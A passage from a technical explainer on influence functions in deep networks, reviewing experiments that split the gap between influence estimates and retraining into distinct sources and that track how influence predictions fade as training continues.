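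Rescaling may not repair influence functions in deep networks. The experiments covered only logistic regression, and some error remained on the audio data and on the smallest samples of film reviews. Damping also lowers leverage, so the size of this error in a deep network depends partly on how much damping the user chooses.

### Five steps from retraining to the influence estimate

Deep networks add other differences between influence estimates and retraining. Bae and colleagues separated these differences by starting with retraining from scratch and changing one thing at a time until they reached the influence estimate.

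1. **Warm start.** Retrain from the stored weights instead of the initial ones.
2. **Proximity.** Add a penalty for moving away from the stored weights, which has the same effect as damping.
3. **Non-convergence.** Replace the training loss with one that the stored weights already minimise, so that the network has nothing left to learn from the other examples.
4. **Linearisation.** Replace the network and the loss with local approximations.
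5. **Solver error.** Replace the exact solution with the approximate one that people use in practice.

For each network, they deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. They measured each step by how far it moved the network's outputs on the training data. The table gives average distances, which can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the networks have different kinds of output.

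| Network and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
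| LeNet, MNIST | 7.43 | 5.39 | 3.75 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.39 | 4.87 | 8.60 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer language model, newspaper text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

In every neural network tested, warm start and non-convergence accounted for much more of the disagreement than linearisation and solver error. Bae and colleagues therefore concluded that influence functions disagree with retraining mainly because they estimate a different quantity from the one retraining measures.

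That question concerns the local effect of an example on a finished network. This is how the network would change if further training raised its loss on that example but kept its parameters and its predictions on the training data close to what they were. Bae and colleagues call the resulting parameters the proximal Bregman response function. Influence functions are a first-order approximation to the change in parameters.

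They compared influence estimates with the measured changes in test loss for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. Every column except the last gives Spearman correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Warm-start retraining | Local effect | Local effect, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
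| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

(For the fully connected network, another table in the paper gives a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the local effect.)

### How much the split proves

The correlations with the local effect are better evidence for the estimator than the distances are. Removing one example hardly moves a network that has to stay close to its previous predictions. The linearisation and solver distances each compare two versions of this tiny change, so both would be small even if the estimates were poor. An estimator that always predicted no change could also produce small distances, but it couldn't reach a correlation of 0.98.

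The order of the steps affects their sizes too. The proximity penalty is added before the new loss, so it restricts a network that is still learning. If the new loss came first, the network would have little left to learn when the penalty was added, and the proximity step would probably be much smaller. The distances also aren't shares of a total, because a later step can undo part of an earlier one.

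The low correlations with retraining are weaker evidence than they seem, because with only 20 deletions, chance alone produces correlations of about ±0.23. The deleted examples were also chosen at random from about 6,000 images, so even slight noise in retraining could hide their effects.

Bae and colleagues reduced seed noise by retraining from scratch with the same initial weights and, for the original number of epochs, the same batch order. Different initial weights therefore can't explain the large warm start step. The step reflects the effect of leaving the example out from the beginning rather than only at the end, and any differences that arose later in training. Part of it may be arbitrary, because training can amplify even tiny changes.

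The third step may also contain noise, because batch order affects ordinary training even near a minimum. In the replacement loss, each example's term has zero gradient at the stored weights, so batch order has little effect while the network stays near them. The step therefore removes much of the noise from batch order as well as the extra learning.

A result from Bae and colleagues shows that these problems account for much of the disagreement. They continued training twice from the stored weights, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and took the difference in parameters as the effect of removal. Across four datasets, the Pearson correlation with influence estimates rose from a range of 0.05 to 0.44 to a range of 0.52 to 0.92. A shift common to all the deletions doesn't affect a correlation, so it can't explain the improvement. Either the drift had changed how the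 test loss responded to deletions, as it may have in Epifano and colleagues' test on MNIST, or the paired runs shared some of their noise.

Bae and colleagues varied one setting at a time for the fully connected network. Longer training reduced non-convergence, and greater width reduced linearisation error. Weight decay reduced all five differences. Stronger damping reduced linearisation and solver error but increased the proximity step, so the influence estimate was closer to the quantity it approximates, but that quantity was further from the result of retraining. Depth had no strong effect, unlike in the experiments of Basu and colleagues.

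### Why predictions fade as training continues

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) examines how long an influence estimate remains valid if training continues. Schioppa and colleagues prove that the formula doesn't need a convex loss. If the Hessian is invertible at a stationary point (a point with zero gradient), a slightly reweighted loss has a stationary point nearby, and the formula approximates its location. However, retraining isn't guaranteed to reach that point.

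Two runs that differ only in the weight of one example can move apart quickly. Let $\epsilon$ be the size of the change in weight and $S$ the sum of the learning rates over all the steps. Under some smoothness conditions, the distance between the two sets of parameters is at most

$$C\,\epsilon\,S\left(1+e^{2AS}\right),$$

where $C$ depends on the gradient of the reweighted examples and $A$ on how sharply the loss and its gradient change with the parameters. This is only an upper limit, so Schioppa and colleagues measured the distance. They gave extra weight to 16 training examples and continued training BERT on sentence sentiment and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The distance did grow exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

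To test predictions, they started from a stored checkpoint and chose 32 training examples and 16 test examples. For each training example, they continued training in a separate run, subtracting a hundredth of that example's loss from the training loss at every step. After each step, they correlated the influence estimates from the checkpoint with the changes in test loss over all 512 pairs of training and test examples. They repeated this 25 times for BERT and 9 times for the ResNet, each time with different examples. The batch order and all other random choices were the same in every run they compared.

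For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps and then fell quickly to around zero. For the ResNet, it peaked at about 0.3 and faded more slowly. The correlations for T5 and a vision transformer, like BERT's, reached a high peak and then declined. Seed noise can't explain the fading, because the random choices were fixed.

The experiment made a much larger change than deleting an example. Each CIFAR-10 training image has a weight of 1/50,000 in the average loss, so subtracting a hundredth of an image's loss is about 500 times as strong as removing the image. The network was therefore trained to get the image wrong. A change this large makes the effect easy to detect, but it probably also makes a first-order estimate fail sooner than it would for a real deletion.

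The estimates also came from the starting weights. As training changes the network's gradients and curvature, these estimates become outdated, even if the example's effect remains perfectly predictable. Using a first-order formula does not make fading inevitable, since MAGIC also uses one and later predicted fixed-seed retraining almost perfectly.

Schioppa and colleagues also found a purely computational failure. When they used the conjugate gradient method to apply the inverse Hessian, the correlations stayed around zero from the start. That method assumes the loss curves upwards in every direction, but the ResNet's Hessian had an eigenvalue of about −5. Conjugate residual, a closely related method without this assumption, gave useful predictions. Someone who tried only the first method could have concluded that influence functions don't work.

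### Estimation error, different targets and noise

Better mathematics or computation reduces estimation error, and more seeds reduce measurement noise, but neither helps if the estimate and the retraining test have different targets. The table is for a user who wants to know the effect of removing an example and retraining.

| Source of disagreement | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Estimation error | Retraining has one exact result, and a better formula comes closer to it. |
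| Linearisation | Estimation error | The true response curves, while the estimate is a straight line. |
| Solver | Estimation error | An exact solution of the same equations would remove it. |
| Proximity | Different target | Damping describes a network held near its stored weights, and retraining lets it move. |
| Non-convergence | Different target, with some noise | Retraining includes extra learning from other examples, and batch order can change it. |
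| Warm start | Different target, noise, or both | Leaving an example out from the beginning can send training along another path. |
| Fading | Different target, with some estimation error | The estimate describes a small change at one checkpoint, and the test measures a larger change after more training. |

The warm start is the hardest to classify because part of the path change averages out over seeds. That part is noise if you want to measure expected influence, but it is part of what you are measuring if you want seed-specific influence.

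Whether damping counts as an error is also debatable. A user may add it only to make the Hessian invertible, and have no interest in a network held near its old weights. For that user, damping introduces an error into the estimate. Saying that the damped estimate has a different target explains why it disagrees with retraining, but doesn't make it a better prediction of the effect of removing training examples.

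### Which question should the estimate answer?

Bae and colleagues argued that influence functions aren't fragile, because they accurately describe the local effect. This defence has become common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the local effect as a way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of the original method. *Steering by Influence* (2026) and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) treat it as what influence functions compute or approximate. But Sindlinger and colleagues still derive influence functions from the older definition, which is based on removing an example and retraining from scratch.

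The local effect is useful for some tasks that don't require knowing what retraining from scratch would do. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of their MNIST training images and ranked the images by each one's local effect on itself. The top 20% contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence functions closely matched this ranking. Schioppa and colleagues used influence estimates to correct a network's mistakes. They took the 50 training examples that most supported a wrong prediction, relabelled them with the right answer, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. This worked much better for BERT than relabelling random examples of the same class, but for the ResNet the success rate rose by only 2% on average.

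Someone who plans to delete data and retrain does need to know how the retrained model would behave. Suppose a company wants to find out whether a model would still produce a harmful answer if certain documents had never been in its training data. The local effect describes how the existing model changes when it is pushed to fit those documents less well. A new model trained without them might learn the same behaviour from other documents, or its training might follow a different path altogether. An estimate that is accurate about the local effect but wrong about the new model would not help the company.

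Bae and colleagues constructed the local effect so that influence functions would be its first-order approximation. The high correlation between the two therefore shows only that the approximation and the computation work. Separate evidence, such as success at finding mislabelled images, is needed to show that the local effect is worth knowing.

Both papers nevertheless separated the local question from retraining too sharply, because estimates of the local effect can carry a good deal of information about actual retraining. In later tests on random halves of the data, EK-FAC influence functions reached a noise-corrected score of about 0.48 on WikiText-2. Schioppa and colleagues wrote that it is incorrect to evaluate influence functions by retraining from scratch. The near-zero correlations in the 2022 experiments seemed to support this, but they came from single deletions of random examples.

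That result came from fine-tuning, which gives runs limited time to diverge, so it may not hold for long training runs. Even MAGIC's predictions were unreliable in the full training run that Lee and colleagues studied, much as one would expect from the 2023 analysis.
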